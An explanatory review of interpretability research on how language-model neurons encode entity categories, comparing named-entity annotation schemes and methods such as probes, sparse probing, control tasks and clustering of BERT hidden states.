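# How language model neurons encode entity categories beyond person, place and organisation

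## Neurons, entities and named-entity classes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Good predictions depend on what the text refers to, such as who "she" is, whether "Washington" is the city or the president, and whether a title belongs to a film or a song. Researchers have therefore looked for the parts of these networks that carry this information. They have found single units that respond to one person or one city, and others that respond to a whole category of entities.

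Sorting neurons by the kind of entity they respond to requires a list of kinds. Researchers often borrow one from named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names in a text and assigning each to a class. Person, place and organisation have been on such lists since the mid-1990s. Later lists added films, vehicles, diseases and dozens of other classes. They were designed for extracting information from news and encyclopedias, so their classes may not match the categories a neural network uses.

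### What a neuron does

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. Within a layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers call it the feed-forward layer) then works on each token's hidden state separately. The neurons this report covers are in the MLP part.

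The standard description of them comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Each neuron is a pair of vectors, both as long as the hidden state. The detecting vector, or key $\mathbf{k}$, determines what the neuron responds to. The writing vector, or value $\mathbf{v}$, is what the neuron adds to the hidden state when it responds. The model takes the dot product of the hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ with the key, which is large when the two point the same way, and passes the result through a simple function $f$. In the plainest case $f$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The outcome is the neuron's activation, and the layer's output is the sum of all the writing vectors, each multiplied by its activation (leaving out a constant term):

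$$a_i = f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Training fixes the two vectors. After that only the activation changes from token to token.

In this made-up example, a model whose hidden states have only three numbers reads the sentence "The singer drove to Las Vegas". One neuron has the key (2, 1, 0) and the value (0, 0.5, 1). At "drove" the hidden state is (0.1, −0.5, 0.2). Its dot product with the key is −0.3, which ReLU turns into zero, so the neuron adds nothing. At "Las" the hidden state is (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) and the activation is 1.3. At "Vegas" the hidden state is (1.5, 1.0, 0.3) and the activation rises to 4.0. The neuron adds 4.0 times its value, or (0, 2, 4), which changes the hidden state to (1.5, 3.0, 4.3). Later layers may use this change to make "Nevada" a more likely continuation.

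The activation peaks at "Vegas" because the model processes text from left to right, and at "Las" the next word could still be "Palmas". This is why Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, record activations at the last token of a name.

The model Geva and colleagues studied has hidden states of 1,024 numbers and 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 65,536 neurons in all. They sampled 160 neurons and computed each one's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. "I love dogs", for example, would give three values, for "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". A neuron in layer 13 responded to prefixes that end partway through a time range, such as "from 11:00 am to". Another, in layer 16, responded to text about television shows. This second neuron may track a topic rather than a kind of entity, since the prefixes that activate it discuss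 episodes and seasons but need not contain the title of any show.

A neuron's output is harder to interpret than the pattern it detects. Geva and colleagues converted each neuron's writing vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top word matched the word that followed the prefix that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 the two words almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to about 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A layer's output also combines many neurons. A typical prefix activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it.

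Newer models complicate the detecting half. As Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, modern MLP layers use a gate, a second detecting vector $\mathbf{g}$, and the activation is a product:

$$a = (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g})\;\mathrm{Swish}(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k})$$

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. In a gated model that uses it, a neuron's activation is a product that can be negative, in which case the neuron adds a negative multiple of its value vector to the output. A search for only the highest activations can therefore miss what the neuron does when its activation is negative.

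### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and features

A neuron often responds to more than one pattern. Geva and colleagues had graduate students in language processing read the 25 prefixes that activated each sampled neuron most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Some of these patterns are closely related, so the average is not a count of unrelated subjects. For example, one neuron in layer 6 responded to military text and to prefixes ending in "base" or "bases". But some neurons do respond to several unrelated things, say French cities and closing brackets, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

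The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents each thing as a direction across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many directions. A model has many more things to represent than it has neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but far more fit if they can overlap slightly, and the number grows very fast with $n$. Overlap causes problems only when two things that share neurons appear together, which seldom happens because most things are rare. A passage about Las Vegas, for example, seldom also concerns a particular enzyme, so the two can share neurons with little interference. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, though a widely held one.

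A model may represent films as a direction in its activations that does not align with any single neuron, so failing to find a "film neuron" does not show that the model has no representation of films. A neuron that responds to every city in a test set may also respond to something that the test set left out, so it may not be specific to cities.

Researchers call a direction of this sort a feature. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Neurons are fixed parts of the model, whereas features are estimates that may differ if the autoencoder is trained differently. The hidden state is the whole vector for one token at one layer, and it contains everything the model has computed at that point. A probe, which is a small classifier, may use all of the numbers in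 a hidden state at once to identify a token as a film, so its accuracy is weak evidence about any one neuron.

SAE features scored only slightly higher than neurons when Ye and colleagues tested both on the same benchmark, even though SAEs were invented to undo superposition. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, probes that predicted properties of a text reached a mean accuracy of 0.846 from SAE features and 0.827 from neurons. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.879 and 0.876. A model with random weights scored 0.798 and 0.837 on the same test, so much of the accuracy doesn't come from what the models learned. Ye and colleagues also examined transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate an MLP layer. Most transcoder features had no similar counterpart among the layer's own neurons, so a feature for songs is weak evidence that the model also has a neuron for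 songs.

### Entities, mentions and five class lists

An entity is a thing that text can refer to, and a mention is the stretch of text that refers to it. The annotation schemes differ in which entities and mentions they include.

MUC-6, the sixth Message Understanding Conference, was a competition for information-extraction systems. Its *Named Entity Task Definition* (1995) lists seven classes: organisation, person and location for names; date and time for temporal expressions; and money and percent for numbers. Under MUC-6's *Guidelines That Pertain to All Three TYPEs*, annotators do not label products such as "Macintosh computers" or "Wall Street Journal". They mark "Clinton" as a person in "the Clinton government", and they also label nicknames, so "the Big Apple" is a location.

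The scheme most familiar to machine-learning researchers came eight years later, from a competition on newspaper text that Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder describe in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*. The scheme mostly kept the MUC conventions for names, dropped dates and numbers, and added a miscellaneous class for every name that the other classes did not cover. This class includes adjectives like "Italian" and events like "1000 Lakes Rally", and accounts for about one in seven entities in the English training data.

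ACE, a US research programme on extracting information from text, also widened the task by including mentions that are not names. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Entities* (2006) distinguish three ways of mentioning an entity: a name ("Joe Smith"), a nominal mention ("the guy wearing a blue shirt") and a pronoun ("he"). Annotators mark all of them and group those that refer to the same entity. Mentions can be nested, so "US Secretary of State Madeline Albright" contains four mentions of three entities. ACE has only seven entity types. One of them, the geo-political entity (GPE), merges a nation with its region, its government and its people.

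The Linguistic Data Consortium's *OntoNotes Release 5.0*, a large annotated corpus, returned to labelling names, but with more classes. It has eleven for names and seven for dates and quantities. *Few-NERD* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2021) has 8 broad classes and 66 fine ones, applied to 188,238 sentences from Wikipedia. Its "art" class includes music, film, written art, broadcast and painting, and its miscellaneous class includes diseases, awards, currencies, gods, languages and laws. It leaves out dates and numbers.

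| Scheme | Classes for names or entities | Classes for dates and numbers | Mentions marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUC-6 | organisation, person, location | date, time, money, percent | names |
| CoNLL-2003 | person, location, organisation, miscellaneous | none | names |
| ACE (2006) | person, organisation, GPE, location, facility, vehicle, weapon | none among the entity types | names, nominals, pronouns |
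| OntoNotes 5.0 | person; nationality, religious or political group; facility; organisation; GPE; location; product; event; work of art; law; language | date, time, percent, money, quantity, ordinal, cardinal | names |
| Few-NERD | person, location, organisation, art, building, product, event, miscellaneous (66 fine types) | none | names |

The invented sentence "In 2005 the singer drove her Ford Taurus to Las Vegas", a longer version of the earlier one, shows how much the schemes differ. The labels below follow from each scheme's published rules.

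| Words | MUC-6 | CoNLL-2003 | ACE (2006) | OntoNotes 5.0 | Few-NERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | date | – | – | date | – |
| the singer | – | – | person (nominal) | – | – |
| her | – | – | person (pronoun) | – | – |
| Ford Taurus | – | miscellaneous | vehicle | product | product: car |
| Las Vegas | location | location | GPE | GPE | location: GPE |

Only "Las Vegas" gets a label from all five. The MUC-6 guidelines use the car's name as an example and tell annotators not to tag it, "not even for 'Ford'". The Few-NERD entry may overstate how much of the name is labelled as a car, since Ding and colleagues give an example in which only "Tang" in "BYD Tang" is the car. This suggests that "Ford" might be labelled separately as a company.

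Suppose that a model contains a neuron for makes of car. Whether a researcher could find it would depend on the labels used. A researcher with MUC-6 labels could not find it, because "Ford Taurus" is unlabelled in that data, just like "drove". With CoNLL-2003 labels, the neuron would match the miscellaneous class poorly, since that class also includes "Italian" and the names of rallies, which do not activate it. With Few-NERD labels, it would closely match the car class.

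### What the class lists leave out

Abstract concepts are the clearest gap in these schemes. None of the five gives "democracy" a class in "Democracy is fragile", because it is neither a name nor one of ACE's seven entity types. OntoNotes has a separate layer that links expressions with the same referent, without a fixed list of types, but its annotators skip abstract noun phrases there too. One exception is CRETA's *Entity annotations*, from a text-analysis centre in Stuttgart, which includes a class for the theoretical concepts of a particular field.

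Unnamed descriptions are covered slightly better, because ACE includes some of them. In "Who will be the next President?" its annotators mark "the next President" as a person whose identity is open. In "She is running for President" they do not mark "President", because it refers to a job. But ACE covers descriptions only of its own entity types. "The song she wrote for her father" gets no class in any of the five schemes, because ACE has no class for songs and the schemes that do have one require a title.

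Some entities belong to several categories at once. A museum is both a building and an institution with a staff. The research company BBN notes that museums are facilities under the ACE guidelines and organisations under its own, and neither choice is wrong. Similarly, Few-NERD lists *The Count*, a text adventure, as an example of written art, although the scheme also has a class for games. Context can show which entity a shared name refers to, as when Ding and colleagues label "London" as music in a passage about an album of that title, but it can't settle whether a museum should be classed as a building. If a neuron responded to museums along with concert halls and town halls, one scheme would count its response to museums as an error and another would count it as a success.

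### Mention, kind and individual

Suppose a neuron is active at "Las Vegas". It might encode only that the text mentions an entity, in which case it should also be active at "Ford Taurus" and "Joe Smith". It might encode the kind of entity, and be active at "Reno" and "Baghdad" but not at "Ford Taurus". Or it might encode the specific entity, and be inactive at "Reno" but active when the text calls Las Vegas "Sin City".

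Annotated datasets differ in which of these readings they can test. In CoNLL-2003 each word carries a tag, and the tag O means "outside any entity". Comparing O with all the other tags tests for mentions, and comparing the class tags tests for kinds. The labels alone cannot test for individuals, because "Las Vegas" and "Baghdad" carry the same tag. ACE does record identity by grouping mentions, but only within one document. The Italian research institute FBK later linked the ACE mentions to Wikipedia, and had to treat names and descriptions differently. It linked "George Bush" to the article on that man, but linked a nominal mention to an article on the relevant sense of the word. A description like "the singer" states the kind and leaves the individual to context. A bare name identifies the individual without stating the kind, which a model has to supply from what it learned in training.

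Neurons for entity mentions, entity classes and individual entities are easy to confuse in an experiment. English names begin with capital letters, so a neuron for capitalised words will look like a neuron for mentions unless the experiment includes lower-case text or pronouns. A neuron for cities will look like a neuron for places if most of the places in the data are cities. Yona and colleagues use the term "entity cell" for a neuron tied to one individual entity, and search for neurons that stay strongly active across varied prompts about the same entity. This test isn't sufficient, because a neuron for cities in general would also stay active across prompts about Las Vegas. Distinguishing it from a neuron for Las Vegas requires prompts about another city, such as Reno.

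## Finding category neurons with labelled text

A direct way to look for a city neuron is to take text with the cities labelled, record every neuron's activation at each mention, and see which neurons best predict the labels. A probe makes the prediction, and the methods below differ mainly in how they attribute its accuracy to individual neurons.

### Ranking units by a probe's weights

A linear probe gives each label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations. If $\mathbf{a}$ stands for the activations at one word and $\mathbf{w}_c$ for the weights of label $c$, the probe turns the scores into probabilities like this:

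$$P(c\mid\mathbf{a}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{a}}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\mathbf{w}_{c'}\cdot\mathbf{a}}}$$

Training adjusts the weights between units and labels to make the correct labels of the training words as probable as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged. A large positive weight between a unit and the label "location" means that activity in the unit raises the probability of that label, and a large negative weight means that activity lowers it.

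Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, turned such weights into a ranking. They added two penalties to the quantity that training minimises, a combination called the elastic net:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log P(c_i\mid\mathbf{a}_i) + \lambda_1\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_2^2$$

The $\lambda_1$ penalty pushes weights to zero when they contribute little. The $\lambda_2$ penalty spreads weight across units that carry the same information, where the probe might otherwise keep one and drop the rest. For each label, Dalvi and colleagues sorted the units by absolute weight and counted how many of the largest it took to reach 25% of the total. A low count means the probe relies on few units for that label. For example, the count is three if ten units have equal weights and one if a single unit holds 40% of the weight.

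Their networks were LSTMs, an older design without MLP layers, so what they call a neuron is one dimension of a hidden state. In their translation models, the label for months of the year needed only a couple of dimensions, while the label for locations drew on many. The ten words that most activated one dimension were nine months and "presidential". For another dimension, the top ten were all two-digit numbers. Months are an easy case because, unlike places, they form a short, fixed list, so a dimension can cover the whole category by responding to twelve words.

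Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to four language models, including the early transformers BERT and XLNet. They joined the hidden states of all 13 layers into one vector of 9,984 dimensions and used it to predict semantic tags, among them location, organisation and event. For BERT, a probe that used all the dimensions reached 92.09% accuracy, and one retrained on the 400 top-ranked dimensions reached 92.12%. Those 400 dimensions serve the whole tag set, not organisations alone. The organisation tag needed more dimensions than tags for fixed constructions such as "as tall as".

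In BERT, the dimensions for locations were concentrated in layer 0, before any attention, where a word's vector does not yet depend on the rest of the sentence. So these dimensions can reflect that the word is "Baghdad", but they can't distinguish Washington the city from Washington the president.

### Memorised labels and misleading rankings

A probe with thousands of inputs can learn which words go with which labels and ignore everything else about the text. Much of semantic tagging can be solved this way. When Dalvi and colleagues gave each word its most frequent tag, without using any activations, they got 84.2% of the tags right, compared with 90.1% for the probe on a translation model.

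Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed a test for this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) breaks it into two steps. The researcher first gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, and then relabels the corpus accordingly, so that "Vegas" might count as a disease wherever it occurs. The same kind of probe then trains on these labels, which it can only memorise. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

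$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random labels}}$$

Durrani and colleagues measured a selectivity of only 5.77 points for semantic tags when the probe used all 9,984 dimensions from BERT, so the probe must have learned the random labels with about 86% accuracy. With only the top 400 dimensions, selectivity rose to 27.17 points, which implies about 65% accuracy on the random labels. Using fewer dimensions helps a good deal, but a probe with 400 can still memorise many words.

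Researchers disagree about how far to trust selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which uses a prompt instead of a classifier, scored about 94% on real part-of-speech labels and 74% on random ones. This gave it the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite ranking. The paper attributes the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that a model's activations cannot help predict random labels. This assumption looks doubtful, because activations usually reveal which word the model is reading, and the word alone determines its random label.

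A probe can rank neurons poorly even if it memorises nothing. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), Antverg and Belinkov argue that studies of this kind confuse the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. A probe may do well on the top-ranked units because the ranking is good, or because the classifier can succeed with almost any units. For example, Dalvi and colleagues' probe for semantic tags reached 85.6% when retrained on the top 10% of a translation model's dimensions, but still reached 73.4% when retrained on the bottom 10%.

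Weights are also an indirect measure of what a unit encodes. If two units always respond together, the $\lambda_2$ penalty splits the weight between them, and both may rank below a less informative unit that has no duplicate. A unit with small activations also needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the score.

### Probes that may use only k neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) limits what a probe can memorise by using k-sparse probes, which are linear probes with at most $k$ nonzero weights. When $k = 1$, the probe has one neuron, one weight and one threshold. That is far too little to memorise a vocabulary, so the probe's accuracy measures how well that neuron alone predicts the label. The paper also applies its probes to actual MLP neurons.

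The difficulty lies in choosing the neurons. A layer of 8,192 neurons, the size in one of their models, contains about 34 million pairs and 92 billion triples, too many to try. One shortcut is to score each neuron $j$ by how much its average activation differs between words that have the label (the set $P$) and words that do not (the set $N$):

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N} a_{ij}$$

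Gurnee and colleagues compared this simple score with slower methods, including one that searches for the provably best subset. At $k = 1$, the simple score did just as well.

Precision and recall measure how well a probe picks out the words with a given label. Precision is the share of the probe's chosen words that have the label. Recall is the share of the words with the label that the probe chooses. F1 combines the two into one number, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall.

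Suppose a researcher wants a city neuron and has ten labelled mentions and two candidate neurons. All the activations are invented.

| Mention | City? | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | yes | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Paris | yes | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Reno | yes | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Baghdad | yes | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Nevada | no | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Iraq | no | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Ford Taurus | no | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Joe Smith | no | 0.0 | 0.1 |
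| 1000 Lakes Rally | no | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 2005 | no | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Neuron A averages 3.6 on the cities and 1.3 on everything else, a difference of 2.3. For neuron B the averages are 1.5 and 0.2, a difference of 1.3. With $k = 1$ the method selects neuron A. Say that training then gives it a weight of 2 and a constant of −4, so that the probe answers "city" whenever the activation is above 2.0. It picks out six mentions, and four of them are cities. Its precision is 4/6, or 0.67. Since it misses no city, its recall is 1, and F1 is 0.80. With the same threshold, neuron B would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. (A real experiment would choose the neuron and the threshold on one set of mentions and compute the scores on another.)

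Precision and recall together are more informative than F1 alone. High recall with low precision, as with neuron A, suggests that the neuron's category is broader than the label, perhaps places in general, though a polysemantic neuron would produce the same pattern. High precision with low recall, as with neuron B, suggests a narrower category, such as cities in Nevada.

Precision depends heavily on what else is in the data. Without "Nevada" and "Iraq", neuron A would have a precision of 1 and look like a city neuron. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same problem with politicians. If the other examples are random words, few of them refer to people, so a neuron for people in general will look like a politician neuron. If all the examples are people's names, a neuron for anything political will look like one. They had a similar problem with a neuron that identified the titles of scientific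 papers with an F1 above 0.95, even though titles made up less than half of what activated it. Most of the rest were section headings, which had hardly appeared among the randomly chosen counterexamples.

### Occupations and sports

Gurnee and colleagues ran their probes on seven models of the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested over 100 labels. Most of these, such as programming languages and parts of speech, have nothing to do with entities. The 17 entity labels come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fall into five groups: sex or gender, whether someone is alive, six occupations (actor, athlete, journalist, politician, researcher and singer), five kinds of athlete, and two US political parties. All 17 subdivide the class of persons, so the experiments test finer categories than named-entity recognition usually does, but no categories outside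 its classes.

The passages in each group mention people with known attributes, and each passage is cut off right after the name. No name appears more than three times in a group, which keeps the probe from selecting a neuron that responds to one famous person. The probe uses activations only from the surname, because a first name often reveals a person's gender.

The researchers found single neurons that predicted gender, and others that predicted whether a person is alive. The neurons for kinds of athlete also looked convincing until the researchers computed each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. Most of these neurons responded to any word connected with the sport, including athletes' names, and the ice hockey neuron appeared to be a neuron for Canada. The one-neuron probes had therefore scored well without finding neurons specific to a kind of person. The passages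 before the names may have contributed, since text that mentions a baseball player tends to be about baseball.

Single neurons encoded facts about people more often in larger models than in smaller ones. Parts of speech and compound words looked much the same in all the models, so this wasn't a general effect of size.

A label that no single neuron predicts well may still be easy to predict from several. This could be due to superposition or, more simply, to the category being a union of narrower ones that each have their own neuron. If a model has one neuron for each sport and none for athletes in general, a probe for athletes would do badly with one neuron and well with five. To tell the two explanations apart, Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking whether the neurons are active together. If each athlete activates only the neuron for their sport, the category is a union. This check fails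 for combinations such as "living female footballer", because separate neurons for the three attributes would all be active at once.

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set individual ones to zero and had the model classify people by gender, occupation and whether they were alive. Zeroing them made very little difference. Perhaps the model had computed the fact earlier and the neuron merely responded to it, or other neurons carried the same information. A high F1 is therefore evidence of what a neuron responds to, but only weak evidence that the model uses it.

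### Places and dates as numbers

Some attributes of entities, such as location and date, are quantities. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the locations of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. They also reported individual space neurons and time neurons that track these quantities.

This extends the search to artworks and headlines, but a time neuron does not specifically encode either category. If it responds to films according to their release dates, it encodes a property that films share with people and news stories, and it may not distinguish between the three. Named-entity schemes have no category that matches such a neuron. They put an expression like "1969" in a date class and a film from 1969 in an art class, without linking the two.

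Control tasks need a small change when the target is a number. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which tests geographic knowledge, shuffles the true values among the entities, retrains the probe on the shuffled data ten times and averages the error. It then reports

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on true values}}{\text{error on shuffled values}}$$

If a probe misplaces cities by 300 km on average, and by 1,200 km after shuffling, the error reduction is 0.75. A value of zero would mean the probe did no better than chance.

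### Finer entity types in whole vectors

Probes on whole hidden states have covered more of the standard classes. In *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, Popovič and Färber (2024) built a named-entity recogniser from two probes. One predicts the class of each token from the hidden state at a single layer, and the other uses attention weights to find where a name begins and ends. On Pythia-6.9B, the largest model in the sparse-probing study, the combination reached an F1 of 83.9% on the four classes of CoNLL-2003 and 78.9% on the eighteen of OntoNotes. The model's internal states therefore carry useful information about classes such as event, law and work of art. However, the probes had 21 million trained parameters, enough to learn a good deal by themselves, and the result does not show whether single neurons encode these classes.

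Popovič and Färber use the class predicted at the last token of a name, so that "New York Film Festival" isn't classed as a city because of "York". This doesn't help with "Harry Potter is a book title", where the words showing that the name refers to a book come after it. A neuron for works of art that stayed inactive at "Potter" would be counted as missing one, although its response was correct given the text up to that point.

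For finer types, the main evidence is about layers. In *NER Retriever*, Shachar, Katz and colleagues (2025) tested which part of a model best separates the entity types in Few-NERD. They sampled 20 of the 66 types, with 20 sentences for each, and took the vector at the last token of every mention. They then measured how similar the vectors were in pairs of mentions, where half the pairs shared a type. Their score, the AUC, is the probability that a same-type pair is more similar than a mixed pair, where chance is 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, they compared 13 components in each of 32 layers, or 416 kinds of vector.

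The best score was 0.78, for the value vectors in the attention part of block 17, about halfway through the model. Attention copies these vectors from one token to another, and they are unrelated to the writing vectors of MLP neurons. Middle and later layers did better than the first and the last. The encoder of T5 11B, an older Google model, came close at 0.74, whereas the best vectors in Mistral 7B and a Gemma 2 model reached only 0.60 and 0.56. Gemma may still distinguish the types well, because the similarity measure uses every number in the vector without reweighting it, so hundreds of dimensions that carry other information can outweigh a few that carry the type. A trained probe could give those few dimensions more weight.

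The study hints that single neurons for fine types are more likely to be found in the middle of a model than at either end. None of these studies ran a one-neuron probe on Few-NERD's types, so we don't know from this evidence whether Llama has a neuron for diseases or awards.

### Concept neurons in Llama 2

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing single neurons for kinds of entity. They mainly studied relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. They suspected that some relations share neurons because they involve the same kind of entity. To check this, they searched Llama-2-13B for neurons specific to 11 concepts, each the kind of thing that some group of facts is about. The concepts include company, landmark, person and superhero, and none of the standard schemes has a separate class for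 superheroes.

The researchers gave the model short openings such as "Lincoln has a", in which the name is the only clue to the concept. For each unit, they averaged the activation over all the tokens of a prompt and ranked the prompts by this average, so they didn't need to train a classifier. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each correct item in the list. Neuron A in the invented example would get 0.85, since the cities come first, second, fourth and sixth. They took the 3,000 units with the highest scores as the concept's neurons.

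These units tended to overlap with those for relations involving the same kind of entity. The company units shared many members with the units for the relation between companies and their chief executives. The landmark units overlapped with those for a landmark's continent, and the city units with those for a company's headquarters. Two random sets of 3,000 out of the model's 1.3 million units would share about seven. The person units had little in common with those for relations like "mother of", which Liu and colleagues attributed to "person" being such a general concept. Most units belonged to either a concept or a relation, not both.

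This is some of the better evidence for units tied to kinds of entity beyond the usual three, but it has clear limits. The figure of 3,000 is a cutoff in a ranking, so it doesn't measure how many good company neurons the model has. The units are also not quite neurons, because Liu and colleagues count a neuron's two detecting vectors separately and include each number in a layer's output as a unit. Averaging over tokens hides which part of the prompt a unit responded to, and a unit that responds to words like "Corporation" would rank high for companies without encoding what a company is. Liu and colleagues switched off the relation units to see what the model could no longer do, but did not do this with the concept units.

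### Only labelled categories can turn up

These methods can miss a category that has no label, just as a search with MUC-6 labels would miss a neuron for makes of car. Researchers have chosen labels according to the data available. Gurnee and colleagues used occupations because Wikidata records them, and Liu and colleagues took their 11 concepts from an existing collection of facts.

A neuron's real category may also overlap only partly with the labelled one. Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron in Pythia-6.9B that scored well for verbs responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive verbs or to past participles in certain positions. Grammar has no standard name for this set of verbs. They also found French neurons by probing for the language of a text, but one of them was also active on French names and other words closely tied to France in text that was not in French.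 Someone who had started from nationality labels might have found the same neuron and described it as a neuron for French people and things.

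## Grouping mentions by their internal states

Researchers can also derive categories from the model by grouping words with similar hidden states and then naming the groups. The grouping needs no labelled text, so it can find categories that no annotation scheme contains. But it uses whole hidden states, so it doesn't by itself show what single neurons encode.

### Clustering words in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) studied the 12-layer version of BERT, which reads the text on both sides of each word. They started with 250,000 news sentences, containing about 5 million tokens. To save memory, they kept only about 210,000 tokens, dropping words that occur only once, grammatical words such as "the", and tokens that occur more than ten times. They ran the sentences through BERT and recorded each remaining word's hidden state at every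 layer. Where BERT splits a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors. A word has a different hidden state in each sentence, so two occurrences of "Georgia" can end up in different groups.

At the start, every vector is a cluster of its own. The algorithm then merges two clusters at a time, always choosing the pair whose merger adds least to the spread of the vectors within clusters. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with means $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$, the added spread is

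$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_A - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B\rVert^2$$

Suppose that each hidden state had only two numbers, and that "Derbyshire" were at (1, 4), "Yorkshire" at (1, 5) and "Reno" at (4, 4). Merging the two counties would increase the total squared distance between points and their cluster's mean by 0.5. Merging Reno with Derbyshire would increase it by 4.5, and with Yorkshire by 5. The counties therefore merge first, and adding Reno to them would then increase the total by about 6.2. Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 clusters, a number they chose by trial to avoid very large and very small clusters.

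Three annotators then examined 279 clusters picked at random from the last layer. They saw each cluster's words and the sentences these came from, decided whether the group was meaningful and, if so, gave it one or more labels. They judged 243 clusters (87%) meaningful. People can find something in common among almost any words, so it would help to know how many randomly assembled groups they would also judge meaningful. The annotators also looked at 187 pairs of neighbouring clusters in the merging tree, and judged that 142 of the pairs would form a larger meaningful group.

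Dalvi and colleagues tagged the words automatically to compare the clusters with existing linguistic labels. They counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same label. Of the 1,000 clusters in the last layer, 30% matched a part of speech, 23% a capitalisation pattern and 10% a semantic tag (the tag set includes location, organisation and event). When they merged the parts of speech into nine broad categories, the part-of-speech match rate rose to 50%.

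To match a label, a cluster must fit inside it, but the label can be much larger. Fifty clusters of places would all match "location". The clusters that failed to match a semantic tag must therefore mix words with different tags, unless the automatic tagger made mistakes. The low match rate for semantic tags doesn't mean that the clusters are too fine.

### Clusters within and across the standard classes

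Many of the clusters are narrower than any class in the schemes described earlier, and most have several labels. The table sorts the annotators' labels for some of these clusters by the kind of property they describe.

| Cluster | Kind of entity | Origin or field | Spelling or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-shire" counties | county | – | ends in "-shire" |
| Californian places | city or county | California | – |
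| Arab names | person | Arab region | – |
| South Asian surnames | surname | Indian subcontinent | capitalised |
| ice hockey clubs | club | ice hockey | capitalised |
| cities in capitals | city | – | all capitals, first word of the sentence |
| Swedish names | name, no class given | Sweden | – |
| women's roles | role of an unnamed person | women | – |

The "-shire" cluster could reflect either meaning or spelling, since its members share both. The city names in capital letters are probably datelines, because news reports often open with a city name written that way. If so, the cluster reflects a newspaper convention as much as a kind of entity. First names and surnames form separate clusters partly because the method treats each word separately, so it has no single vector for "Joe Smith".

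Two clusters do resemble standard classes. Decimal numbers split into percentages and amounts of money, which are also separate classes in MUC-6 and OntoNotes. The two clusters are neighbours in the tree, so the next merger would have combined them into one cluster of decimal numbers.

The cluster of women's roles contains "Moms", "Granny", "Aunt", "Maid" and "Nanny". No named-entity class covers this cluster, although ACE would mark many of these words as nominal mentions of persons. The cluster also includes "housekeeping" from a sentence praising welfare staff for catching a benefits error, where the word does not refer to a woman. The cluster of Arab names includes the footballer Musa from a list of players shown yellow cards, though nothing in the sentence indicates his background. In both cases, the word's associations seem to have outweighed its use in the sentence.

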